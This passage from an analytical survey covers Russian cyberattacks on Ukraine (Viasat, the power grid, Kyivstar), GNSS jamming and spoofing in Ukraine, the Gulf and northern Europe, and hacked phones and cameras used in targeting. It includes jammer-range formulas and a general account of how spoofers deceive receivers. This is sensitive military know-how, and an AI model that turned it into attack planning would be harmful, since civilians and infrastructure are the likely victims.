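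The political scientist Thomas Rid wrote on Twitter that the attack was less sophisticated and had needed less preparation than people had expected, according to CyberScoop. If so, a hacking operation can sometimes be ready for a set date without years of work. This weakens the argument that cyber operations are too slow to coordinate with an offensive, at least when the army chooses when to attack.

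### Did Ukraine's army lose its communications?

Viasat said that the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly, but some Ukrainian forces used its KA-SAT network through other companies. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) reports that Reuters found government contracts showing that KA-SAT had served military and police units.

Much of the dispute over the Viasat hack's military effect comes from one remark. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the hack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many people took him to mean military communications. Months later, in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he said he had meant only the satellite service, which the armed forces used as a backup. He said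 their main links were landlines, which kept working.

Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Commanders who defended Kyiv did describe a collapse of communications. One tank brigade commander said they were "completely paralyzed", but he and others blamed jamming and did not mention Viasat. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the hack to have a huge effect, and that mobile networks never went down.

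Bateman considers it plausible that the hack made these problems worse, since soldiers under fire might not know whether jamming or hacking had cut a link. EuRepoC (2023), a European project that tracks cyber incidents, judged that the hack had a limited effect on military and police communications. Both Ukraine and Viasat had reasons to play down the damage, so the lack of confirmed military losses is not strong evidence that there were none.

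The effect of the hack also depended on how well the jamming worked. The commanders said Russia had jammed satellite networks as well as radios. Where the jamming succeeded, units would have lost their satellite connection even without the hack. The hack could have made the most difference beyond the jammers' range, for units with no other backup. Any advantage was probably short-lived, because terminals for Starlink, a rival satellite network, began to arrive four days later.

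A March 2022 cyberattack on Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline provider, showed that an army can stay connected during a large civilian outage. The network lost 85% of its connectivity, partly because the company cut off most private and business customers to keep service for the military and critical infrastructure. Ukrtelecom restored most of the service by the next day, and Kyiv said that military operations were unaffected.

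### Power cuts and Kyivstar

In April 2022 Sandworm, the GRU hacking group that had caused the 2016 power cut, tried to cause another with an updated version of the same malware. Zhora said the hackers had planned to cut power to between 1.5 and 2 million people. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET stopped the attack before anyone lost power.

On 10 October the group succeeded in causing a power cut. Mandiant's report on the incident, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), found that the hackers had entered a Ukrainian organisation's network by June 2022 and may have had access to its control system for up to three months. They then used that system's own software to cut the power, probably by opening circuit breakers at substations. On the same day Russia began several days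 of missile strikes on infrastructure in Ukrainian cities, including the city where the organisation was located.

The power cut had little obvious military value, because Russia was already attacking the same kind of target with missiles. In early November President Volodymyr Zelensky said recent Russian strikes had cut power to 4.5 million people. Ukraine would still have had a severe electricity crisis if the hackers had failed.

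The attack on Kyivstar, a mobile phone operator, had a much larger effect of its own. It cut off about 24 million users on 12 December 2023, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Hackers Were Inside Ukraine Telecoms Giant For Months, Says Cyberespionage Chief*. Illia Vitiuk, who ran cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. Kyivstar restored service nationwide by 20 December, The Moscow Times (2024) reported.

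Vitiuk said the attack seriously affected civilians but not military communications, because the armed forces used different protocols. In the account published by the SSU (the security service, also known as the SBU), he did not link the outage to any offensive. The hackers tried to strike again while Kyivstar was recovering, which suggests they wanted a long civilian outage. To get it, they gave up the hidden access to the country's main mobile operator that they had held for at least seven months.

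Later attacks did less damage. One in December 2024 disrupted state registries, and for several weeks people could not register marriages or sell cars digitally. Another in March 2025 stopped online ticket sales at the state railway, but trains kept running.

Russian hackers shifted towards targets connected with combat in the first half of 2024, and towards staying hidden in those targets' systems, according to a Ukrainian government report summarised in hi-tech.ua's *russian hackers began to attack Ukrainian combat monitoring and logistics systems*. *GRU hackers who attacked Kyivstar identified*, from the SSU, reports that the SSU had prevented intrusions into 1,700 soldiers' devices. Such hacking could help Russia find targets to strike.

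### What the evaluations measured

Researchers disagree about the campaign partly because they measured different things. Bateman and CSIS mainly asked whether cyberattacks had much effect, while Microsoft and Ukrainian researchers looked for signs that Russia had coordinated them with physical attacks. The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is coordinating missile strikes, cyberattacks and information operations* reports on one study, by Ukraine's Economic Security Council and the communications agency Truman. SSSCIP, Ukraine's state cybersecurity service, gives another assessment in *Russian Cyber Operations*, its report on the first half of 2025.

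| Assessment | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bateman | Known effects of cyberattacks in 2022, compared with those of missiles, artillery and jamming | Modest help at the start, negligible damage afterwards |
| CSIS | 30 incidents from 2000 to 2020 and 47 from November 2021 to May 2022 | More attacks, lower average severity, no significant change in targets |
| Microsoft | Hostile network activity, compared with the time and place of fighting | Frequent overlap, and a few attacks on the same targets |
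| Economic Security Council and Truman | Examples of strikes, cyberattacks and propaganda at about the same time | Widespread coordination, but "not an absolute constant rule" |
| SSSCIP | Sandworm's attacks and missile strikes in early 2025 | A correlation that is "not always present" |

Bateman compared 3,654 missile strikes with about 50 destructive cyberattacks in the first four months of the invasion. Like Kostyuk and Zhukov's counts, these totals could hide a single well-timed hack that mattered, but Bateman also looked for one and found no clear example after the first day. Cyberattacks came closest to matching physical attacks in disrupting civilian communications. By 1 May 2022, they had caused five major disruptions at telecoms providers, compared with 21 caused by strikes or wartime financial problems.

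When Bateman published his paper in December 2022, the public did not know of any wartime power cut caused by hackers. Mandiant revealed the October one eleven months later. Bateman had assumed that hidden operations existed but were not vastly more effective than the known ones. The October attack fits that assumption, since it was serious but did far less than the missiles.

The CSIS study rated each incident from 0 (no cyber activity) to 10 (massive deaths). None of Russia's 28 attacks on Ukraine before the full invasion scored above 5, and the average fell afterward. But an increase in minor attacks can lower the average even if the number of serious attacks stays the same. For example, adding thirty attacks rated 2 to ten rated 4 lowers the average from 4 to 2.5.

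The finding about targets also rests on few cases. Three of the 28 earlier attacks and four of the 47 later ones were against military targets, so a statistical test could easily miss a real change. The later data came from Microsoft and the Ukrainian government and ended in May 2022, so they exclude the October power cut and the Kyivstar attack. The study is good evidence that most Russian cyberattacks were not aimed at Ukraine's military, but it provides little evidence about whether a few of them helped Russian forces.

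### Does matching timing show joint planning?

The best evidence of joint planning comes from the first day. Just as the invasion began, the GRU attacked a network that Ukrainian forces used, along with hundreds of other systems. Such timing would be hard to achieve by accident, but it does not require close cooperation, because the hackers only had to know the date.

After that, the evidence becomes much weaker. Microsoft found that hostile network activity often overlapped with heavy fighting in the first six weeks. Bateman points out that Microsoft compared the two by *oblast*, or province, which averages more than 9,000 square miles. Network activity and fighting were both high or both low in 15 oblasts and did not match in nine. If each oblast had an even chance of matching, at least 15 of the 24 would match about 15% of the time. A match might also occur because a region with a large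 city has more computers to hack and more targets to bomb.

Individual cases have similar problems. On 1 July 2022 the energy company DTEK reported a failed cyberattack while Russian forces were shelling one of its power plants. Zhora called this coordination. But Russia also shelled the plant before and after the cyberattack, and the hackers might have been targeting one of DTEK's many other facilities. Bateman finds Dnipro a more convincing case, because a wiper hit a local government agency there on 11 March, the day of the first major strikes on the city. He still estimates that the military benefit was between zero and marginal.

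Russia bombs Ukraine so often that cyberattacks are likely to coincide with strikes by chance. If Russia struck a region on one day in five, at random, an unrelated cyberattack there would have a 49% chance of falling on the same day as a strike or in the two days before one. Researchers therefore can't show coordination just by listing matching dates, and would need to compare days with cyberattacks to similar days without them.

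The October 2022 power cut is harder to dismiss. The hackers may have had their tool ready up to three weeks early, which suggests that they were waiting for a particular moment. But Proska and colleagues said they lacked the evidence to assess a link with the missile strikes. They also saw signs of poor coordination among the hackers. Someone had carefully removed traces of the attack from the control system, but a wiper deployed two days after the power cut hit only the office network, even though wiping the control system could have helped to hide the attack.

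In some coordinated attacks, the physical attack enabled the cyberattack. SSSCIP found that the GRU ran some cyber operations during large missile and drone attacks because the strikes made it harder for defenders to respond in time. Its report does not claim that the hacking made those strikes more accurate or helped the missiles get through.

### Why the effect was small

Ukraine's defence was one reason Russian cyberattacks did not cause more disruption. Its experts had dealt with Russian attacks for years, and foreign governments and companies helped them a great deal. Amazon sent portable storage devices for backing up government data, and much of that data moved to computers abroad. Ukraine's many separate internet providers also made it difficult to disconnect the country with one attack. The failed attack on the power grid in April 2022 is good evidence that defenders sometimes stopped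 the hackers. Wipers, which are programs that erase data, often succeeded in destroying it without stopping the victims' work, which is evidence of resilience.

Poor Russian planning probably contributed too. SWP notes that many ground troops did not know they were about to invade, and that secrecy and mistrust made it hard for agencies to plan together. But poor planning does not explain why the cyberattacks were strongest on the first day, when secrecy should have been the greatest obstacle. Bateman's emphasis on limited capacity fits the later decline better. Russia introduced four new kinds of wiper in the first week, then used up its prepared tools faster than it could replace them. If its leaders expected a short war, they had little reason to save any.

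As the war went on, missiles were usually easier to use than cyberattacks. By early 2023 bombing had at times disabled more than 40% of Ukraine's power grid, according to SWP, while the April 2022 cyberattack had disabled none of it. In peacetime, cyberattacks are useful mainly because they are deniable and can reach targets across a border, but these advantages mattered little when Russia was already firing missiles at every part of Ukraine. CSIS says Russia may also have saved its best malware for a possible conflict with the West, though this is hard to check.

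Russia still preferred physical attacks in 2026, even against computer networks. In September, drones hit two data centres in Kyiv and disrupted several internet providers, according to *Kyberválka na Ukrajině, září 2026* (2026), a monthly review by the Czech association Team 4 Ukraine. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), using Zelensky's figures, reported that strikes on 13 October damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power.

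Russian hackers may also have preferred spying from the start. In the first four months of the invasion, Ukraine's cybersecurity agency counted 242 operations to gather information and 56 that disrupted systems. Similarly, SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*, on the second half of 2025, found that attackers were moving from quick thefts of data to lasting access. It also recorded no critical incidents and the first fall in incidents from one half-year to the next since the invasion began, from 3,018 to 2,909. The fall is small, and the count is incomplete because military units handle many attacks on the armed forces.

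Estonia's cybersecurity agency, RIA, called 2025 the first year of the full invasion without a cyberattack that had a major effect on Ukrainian society (*War in Ukraine's cyberspace*). It warned against concluding much from one good year, because serious attacks take a long time to prepare. Oleksandr Potii, the head of SSSCIP, told RIA that destructive attacks had not become less frequent, but that defenders were stopping more of them early (*Head of SSSCIP*). Access gained through spying can also be used later for destructive attacks. ESET found that a Russian-aligned espionage group had broken into a Ukrainian grain company in July 2025 and probably passed its access to Sandworm, which wiped the company's data in September (Antoniuk (2026), *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*).

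Bateman concluded in 2022 that cyber espionage had brought Russia little military benefit, partly because its forces made poor use of intelligence. Ukrainian officials now describe it as more useful. Potii said in The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026) that hackers were mapping energy facilities, tracking repair crews and studying how quickly the system recovered. Natalia Tkachuk of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said the hackers did this before strikes to guide the missiles and afterwards to learn what had been destroyed.

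The second task is *battle damage assessment*, finding out what a strike hit so that the next one can be corrected. A drone or satellite can photograph a burnt transformer, but an intruder may be able to learn from the power company's records whether it has a spare and when repairs will finish. Russia could then time another strike for when the power was coming back.

This would be a clear enabling operation, but the officials gave no example of a strike that Russia had changed because of stolen data. Researchers could test for this by checking whether Russia hits repaired equipment sooner at companies it has hacked than at others. Ukraine has good reason to keep the data they would need secret, because Russia could also use it to learn which repairs had succeeded.

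## Jamming and spoofing of navigation and communications, 2014 to 2026

Russia has been jamming signals in Ukraine since 2014, when monitors from the OSCE, a European security organisation, reported interference with their surveillance drones over the Donbas. Ukrainian commanders who lost contact with their units in February 2022 blamed Russian jamming. Both armies now jam every day, and similar interference affects ships and airliners far from any front. Much of this interference targets satellite navigation.

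### How a receiver finds its position

A navigation satellite continuously transmits the time and its own location. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and works out the distance:

dᵢ = c × (Tᵢ − b)

Here dᵢ is the distance to satellite i, c is the speed of light, Tᵢ is the measured travel time and b is the error of the receiver's own clock. The three coordinates of the receiver's position and its clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of a millionth of a second in one travel time changes the calculated distance by 300 metres. The American GPS is the best known of these systems, and Russia, China and the European Union run others that work in much the same way.

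The satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, and their signals reach the ground with a power of around 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Receivers can pick out such a faint signal only because they know its pattern in advance. In clear line of sight, the power that a receiver gets from a jammer is

P = Pⱼ × (λ / 4πR)²

where Pⱼ is the jammer's power, R is its distance and λ is the wavelength, about 0.19 metres for the main civilian GPS signal. A one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹² watts, which is more than ten thousand times the satellite's signal. If a receiver fails once the interference is a thousand times stronger than the signal, this jammer works out to nearly 50 kilometres. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference*, a 2025 paper on locating jammers, notes that small illegal ones cost as little as $10.

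Hills, buildings and the horizon limit a jammer's range, as they do a radar's, so low-flying drones are harder to reach than airliners. Over flat ground, a powerful enough jammer on a 10-metre mast can reach an airliner flying at 10,000 metres from about 425 kilometres away.

### How spoofing differs

A spoofer sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real. It calculates what the satellites' signals would look like at a false position. It transmits imitations with the right codes and data, synchronizes them with true satellite time, and matches their power to that of the real signals, as *Protecting GNSS Against Intentional Interference* (2022) explains. Once the receiver follows the imitations, the spoofer can change their timing to move the calculated position. A cruder spoofer overpowers the real signals and makes the position jump.

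A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position. According to *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025), the vehicle can then switch to a method such as inertial navigation, which tracks its own movements, or terrain matching. A spoofed receiver may report a wrong position without any warning. To detect spoofing, engineers look for sudden jumps, disagreement with inertial sensors, and the extra power and distortion that appear when false signals overlap with real ones.

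Some interference has features of both jamming and spoofing. *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring* (2020) describes signals from Syria recorded by a receiver on the International Space Station. The signals imitated GPS closely enough to confuse a receiver searching for its first fix, but lacked the data needed to calculate a position. They also imitated almost every GPS satellite at once, although only some of the satellites are above the horizon at any one place on the ground. A receiver built to check for such flaws could have rejected the signals, but an ordinary one up to 1,600 kilometres away could have had trouble starting up.

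Ukraine's Lima system, which protects Kyiv, jams and spoofs. RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reprints the opening of a New York Times report in *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026). The report describes a car near Kyiv that showed its position as Lima, Peru. A drone that accepts such a position may steer the wrong way. If it rejects the position, it must rely on inertial sensors, whose errors grow during flight. Ukraine says the system diverted thousands of drones in three months, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*, found no independent confirmation. Lima also disrupts phone navigation and location apps in Kyiv, according to Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026). RNTF notes that Ukraine does not run the system around the clock.

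### Drones, shells and bombs in Ukraine

RUSI estimated in 2023 that Russian jamming was contributing to the loss of about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month. *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, failed to reach their targets. Jamming caused only part of these losses, because weather, faults and pilot error also bring drones down.

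The share of Russian attack drones "lost" to electronic warfare rose to 45% over two months, apparently in late 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. This overstates how many hits jamming prevented, because some of the lost drones were probably unarmed decoys and air defences would have shot down others. For example, if jamming stopped 45 out of 100 armed drones, and guns and missiles would otherwise have stopped four-fifths of those 45, then jamming prevented nine hits and saved the ammunition needed to shoot down the other 36.

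The steepest published drop in accuracy is for Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did after six weeks. At those rates, the shells needed per hit rose from about 1.4 to 17. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the success rate was also below 10% in confidential Ukrainian assessments. According to the same assessments, American guided bombs were missing by large distances soon after they arrived in 2023.

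Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. If the jammer and the operator use similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to control signal at the drone is

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₒ) × (Rₒ / Rⱼ)²

where Pₒ and Rₒ are the operator's power and distance from the drone, and Pⱼ and Rⱼ are the jammer's. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful and the operator is 10 kilometres from an enemy trench. When the drone is a kilometre short of the trench, a jammer there drowns out the operator by a factor of 81. Move the jammer 20 kilometres behind the trench, and its signal is less than a fifth as strong as the operator's. It would need 441 times the power to have the same effect as before.

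Captain Ihor Shuty, who commands a jamming company in Ukraine's 56th brigade, wrote in June 2026 that trench jamming was dead, according to Dragoman's *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*, a translation of an article from the Ukrainian site Texty. He wrote that drones had made it too dangerous to carry jammers and fresh batteries forward. Units were pulling large jammers, which need a lot of fuel, farther back, and the front line had no jamming cover. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* found in 2025 that Russian forces also use drones to search for jammers.

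### Countermeasures

The most reliable way to protect a drone's control link from jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable back to its operator, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), these drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and can snag or break. Shuty wrote that Russia could not make enough cable kits to use fibre-optic quadcopters as its main strike drone at ranges of 10 kilometres or more, so it still flew old radio-controlled models in large numbers.

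Machine vision lets a drone follow the image of its target without an operator for the last part of the flight. Shuty had seen such drones at ranges of 20 to 30 kilometres, but only occasionally, probably in tests.

An array of several small antennas can help weapons that depend on satellites resist jamming. It combines the antennas' signals so that those from the jammer's direction cancel out. In principle, an array of N antennas can cancel N − 1 jammers in different directions, so defenders have reason to add jammers and attackers to add antennas. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Russian glide bombs have become more resistant to electronic warfare.

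Jamming units adapt too. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), the analyst Thomas Withington says that "any advantage you get is temporary", and a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" describes his methods. Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a signal, so his soldiers switch a jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. Other drones now fly around his position, and the longer route reduces their range.

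Shuty described a quicker version of the circling trick, in which an interceptor drone destroys the trapped aircraft. This is a very small-scale enabling operation, since the jamming keeps the target in one place for a physical attack. The soldiers can also see at once whether it worked.

### Ships and aircraft

Ships broadcast their positions over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so false positions show up on tracking maps. The maritime data company Windward used these broadcasts to measure interference in the Gulf during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025. Its *Middle East on the Precipice* gives an average of 972 affected ships a day from 15 to 18 June, with a peak of 1,155. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) puts the total for the following weekend at about 1,600, including small craft.

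After the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March. Its later review, *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, reports 978,000 "events" in the first quarter, 98% of them in the Gulf, but one ship can account for many events. The worst days of 2026 look similar to those of June 2025 when measured by the number of ships affected.

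The false positions were often obviously wrong. In May 2026, tracking data showed about 120 ships in a circle inland near Abu Dhabi, with speeds of nearly 50 knots but no change of position, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026). Others were more plausible and therefore more dangerous. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes false tracks running straight towards the Strait of Hormuz, which MarineTraffic's analysts attributed to spoofing.

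The harm that navigation interference does to shipping is hard to separate from the effects of the rest of the war. In one clear case of harm, Qatar halted navigation for two days in October 2025 because of a GPS disruption. But when two tankers collided near Hormuz in June 2025, amid heavy jamming, the Emirati energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement. In the week from 9 to 15 March 2026, JMIC (2026), a maritime security centre, listed only three cargo ships passing through the strait with AIS on, but attacks on shipping would have kept most crews away even if their navigation had worked. Crews who do sail have few good alternatives to GPS. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* describes a laboratory that navigates by mobile phone masts, but reports that insurers have not approved improvised replacements for GPS.

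Israel has disrupted satellite navigation over its own territory since October 2023 to protect against drones and missiles. Phones in Israel and Lebanon often showed their location as Beirut's airport. The United Nations' aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events worldwide from January 2023 to September 2024, an average of about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. The two groups counted different things, but a gap this large suggests that official reports miss many cases.

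Russia is usually suspected when navigation signals are disrupted in northern Europe. On 9 November 2026, seven aircraft had navigation problems while approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and all landed safely with help from controllers. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) attributes the interference to Russian warships in the North Sea. An unsigned analysis, HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, found that about 80 aircraft lost GPS for 19 minutes, and traced the source to the sea north of the Dutch island of Texel. This kind of analysis can locate a jammer because every affected aircraft must have been above the jammer's horizon, but it cannot identify who operated it.

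Later that month, interference spread around Stockholm, Helsinki and Tallinn. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight broke off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, then landed on time from another direction. *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that a Danish naval officer suspected a Russian show of strength, while Sweden's transport agency declined to name a culprit without evidence. Drones attacked a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland that weekend, so the jamming may also have been an attempt to stop them. Windward says Russia jams around all its oil export ports to stop drones.

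### Where hacking and jamming meet

Older jammers had circuits built for particular signals. A *software-defined radio* creates and interprets signals in software, so the same device can run different programs to listen to a drone, jam it or imitate its operator. For a time, Secret's soldiers imitated Russian operators by sending their drones a command to reconnect. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. This attack works through the protocol and message layers, two of the four that Olson and his colleagues proposed, and many people would call it hacking. But a jamming unit carried it out with an antenna and needed no prior access to a Russian network.

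An attacker can disrupt satellite communications by jamming the radio signal near the user or by breaking into the ground systems that manage the network, as Russia did with Viasat. The company that runs the service can do so more easily by cutting off a user's access. Shuty wrote that after Russian forces lost their access to Starlink, the threat from drones they had controlled through it disappeared.

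Armed forces have reorganised to use hacking and jamming together. The US Army's 11th Cyber Battalion sends teams into the field with equipment for both. Germany's cyber service includes electronic warfare battalions, and in 2025 Britain announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. But China dissolved its combined Strategic Support Force in 2024, so armed forces do not agree on how closely to integrate hacking and jamming.

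Hacking and jamming units took part in the June 2025 strike on Iran. Space Force electronic warfare units helped the bombers attack safely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*. The magazine mentions a small jammer among the Space Force's known equipment, but officials declined to identify the systems the units used.

### Has jamming done more than hacking?

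Jamming has almost certainly had more effect on the battlefield so far than hacking. Bateman concluded that traditional jamming gave Russia a tactical edge in the battle for Kyiv, while a military effect from the Viasat hack was plausible but unconfirmed. For about three years, jamming and air defences prevented both sides from systematically striking each other's supply lines from the air, according to *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects battlefield air interdiction*, by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Armies have also adopted drones that drag kilometres of cable to avoid jamming, which they would hardly have done if it had been a minor nuisance.

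Part of the gap may come from secrecy, since both sides can see a drone fall but may not detect an intrusion. Secrecy is unlikely to explain all of it, because Ukraine's defenders and Western companies found many Russian intrusions, and few of them had a clear effect on combat.

Jamming suits a battlefield because its operators need only a transmitter that covers the right frequency, not months of hidden access. It also works immediately, and they can switch it off and use it again the next day. Even when a new kind of drone defeats a jammer, the jammer still works against the thousands of older drones that the enemy keeps flying.

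Jamming's weaknesses are also physical. A jammer affects only receivers within range, often including those of its own side, and it reveals its position whenever it transmits. An army has to move it close enough to the target, supply it with power and protect it from drones sent to find it. Jamming cannot give an army access to a power company's repair schedule or a network on another continent. Much of the jamming in Ukraine has also been defensive, so its success there is better evidence that it can defeat an attack than that it can enable one.

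## Hacked phones, apps and cameras as sources of targets, 2016 to 2026

Hacking a phone or camera near a target can help an army hit it, because the device may show where the target is now or where it is likely to be later. Investigators have reported this kind of spying in Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The best-known example comes from Israel's killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026.

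In the AWS post *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, Amazon's security researchers proposed the term *cyber-enabled kinetic targeting* for campaigns that use hacking to support physical attacks. They distinguish these from "cyber-kinetic" operations, in which the hacking itself does the physical damage, as Stuxnet did.

### From a hacked device to a strike

To turn a hacked device into a successful strike, an attacker usually has to complete six steps:

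1. Get access to the device, for example a street camera or a bodyguard's phone.
2. Obtain a location or an image from it.
3. Identify the person or object at that location.
4. Confirm, shortly before the attack, that the target is still there.
5. Attack before the target leaves.
6. Assess the damage before any further attack.

How quickly the attacker must act depends on whether the target can move. A month-old picture of a power station is still useful, but a truck that drives away at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes.

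Years of collection also help intelligence officers predict where a person will be. They call a record of where people go and when a *pattern of life*, and use it to choose a time in advance when the target will probably be within reach. They still need to confirm the target's location on the day, because even people with regular habits sometimes change their plans.

Street cameras are well suited to this work. Chatellier (2026), in *Connected cameras*, an article for France's data protection authority, notes that they show building entrances, vehicle movements and guards from ground level, while satellites and drones show them from above. Street cameras are also cheap for the attacker because the other side has already bought and installed them.

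### Soldiers' phones and tablets

The first case to attract wide attention was an Android app for Ukrainian gunners. Yaroslav Sherstuk, an artillery officer, wrote the app, which cut the time needed to aim the D-30, a Soviet-era howitzer, from minutes to under 15 seconds. He said that about 9,000 people used it. According to CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016), a hacking group called Fancy Bear hid spying software in a copy of the app and spread the copy on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014 through 2016. CrowdStrike linked the group to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The company suggested that the software could have revealed the guns' general location, and reported that Ukraine had lost more than 80% of its D-30s.

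The loss figure was wrong because CrowdStrike had taken it from a blogger who misread estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank. The institute told the American broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) that most of the apparent drop came before the war, when it revised its estimates and reassigned some units to the airborne forces (VOA's *Think Tank*). In March 2017 CrowdStrike changed the figure to 15–20%. According to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017), it also deleted a sentence suggesting that the malware might have contributed to heavy losses. CrowdStrike stood by its finding that hackers had infected the app.

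Even the lower figure can't show that the hacking helped Russia destroy guns. CrowdStrike had pointed to heavy Ukrainian losses in July and August 2014, but by its own account the infected app appeared only later that year. The malware also did not use GPS, according to SecurityWeek's *Experts Doubt Russia Used Malware to Track Ukrainian Troops*. It could only estimate a phone's position from the mobile masts the phone used. If a mast serves phones up to 5 kilometres away, it covers about 79 square kilometres, and Russian forces would still have needed a drone or an observer to find a howitzer in that area.

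It is unclear whether any soldier ran the infected copy, because Sherstuk said he personally approved each installation. The case is fair evidence that someone wanted to spy on Ukrainian gunners, but there is no good evidence that Ukraine lost any guns as a result.

In August 2023 Ukraine's security service (the SBU, or SSU) announced that it had stopped Sandworm, the GRU group behind the power cuts, from entering the system that Ukraine's armed forces use to plan operations and share combat data. Russian troops had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield, and the hackers tried to use the tablets' access to spread malware. The service found nearly ten different malware samples.

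CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report*, written jointly by American, British and allied agencies, describes a set of these tools. The malware copied messages, documents and files from military apps about once a day, and some settings files every ten minutes. Daily copies are too infrequent for targeting a moving unit, but they could still help the hackers learn where headquarters are or what the army plans to do next week. The hackers could also connect directly to an infected tablet, which might have given them more recent information.

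According to The Record's *GRU hacking tools targeting Ukrainian military devices detailed by Five Eyes*, the malware was only of low to medium sophistication and its developers made little effort to hide it, but the agencies considered it a serious threat because of what it could collect. No one has publicly linked it to a strike. It may not have led to any if the SBU did stop the hackers in time, but the service also had good reason to play down any data Russia had already taken.

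### The bodyguards' phones

A strike in June 2025 is much better evidence that hacked phones can lead to an attack. On 16 June, the fourth day of Israel's war with Iran, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker about 30 metres under a mountain slope in Tehran. The participants came in separate cars, and none carried a phone. Soon after the meeting began, Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the bunker, aiming at its entrances. According to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, Iranian officials found that Israel had located the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside.

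Once Israel knew whom a guard protected, it could use the guard's phone to find roughly where that official was. It could also compare the locations of several guards' phones. For example, if the guards of five senior officials all gathered at a hillside that none of them normally visited, this would suggest a secret meeting. Khamenei feared assassinations and had ordered larger security details, which gave Israel more phones to track. After Israel killed many commanders and scientists on the first day of the war, Iran banned the guards from carrying phones, but someone broke the rule.

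The New York Times spoke to nine Israeli officials and seven Iranians, so its account has support from both sides, unlike many accounts of hacking. But SecurityWeek's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, a reprint of an Associated Press report, cites Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary that credit Tehran's street cameras with revealing the same meeting. Israel may have used both. Some of the tracking required no hacking because guards posted on social media.

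The bombs killed a few guards but nobody inside the bunker. Israel had used hacking to find its targets, but the rock above the bunker protected them.

### Cameras in southern Israel and Ukraine

Hamas hacked surveillance cameras in southern Israel before its attack of 7 October 2023 and used them to watch army patrols, according to Israeli media reports cited by SecurityWeek. Knowing when patrols pass would help attackers choose a time and a route. But the reports do not establish whether Hamas learned anything from the cameras that it could not have learned by watching the border directly.

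Russia's use of cameras in Kyiv is better documented. On 2 January 2024 Russia launched at least 99 missiles at Kyiv, the surrounding region and Kharkiv, killing at least five people, according to The Kyiv Independent's *SBU blocks surveillance cameras hacked by Russia to identify targets in Kyiv* (2024). Ukraine's security service, the SBU, found that Russian intelligence had taken over two cameras that residents used to watch their surroundings. The hackers changed the angle of one, on an apartment balcony, and streamed its view on YouTube. The cameras recorded air defences at work and showed nearby infrastructure.

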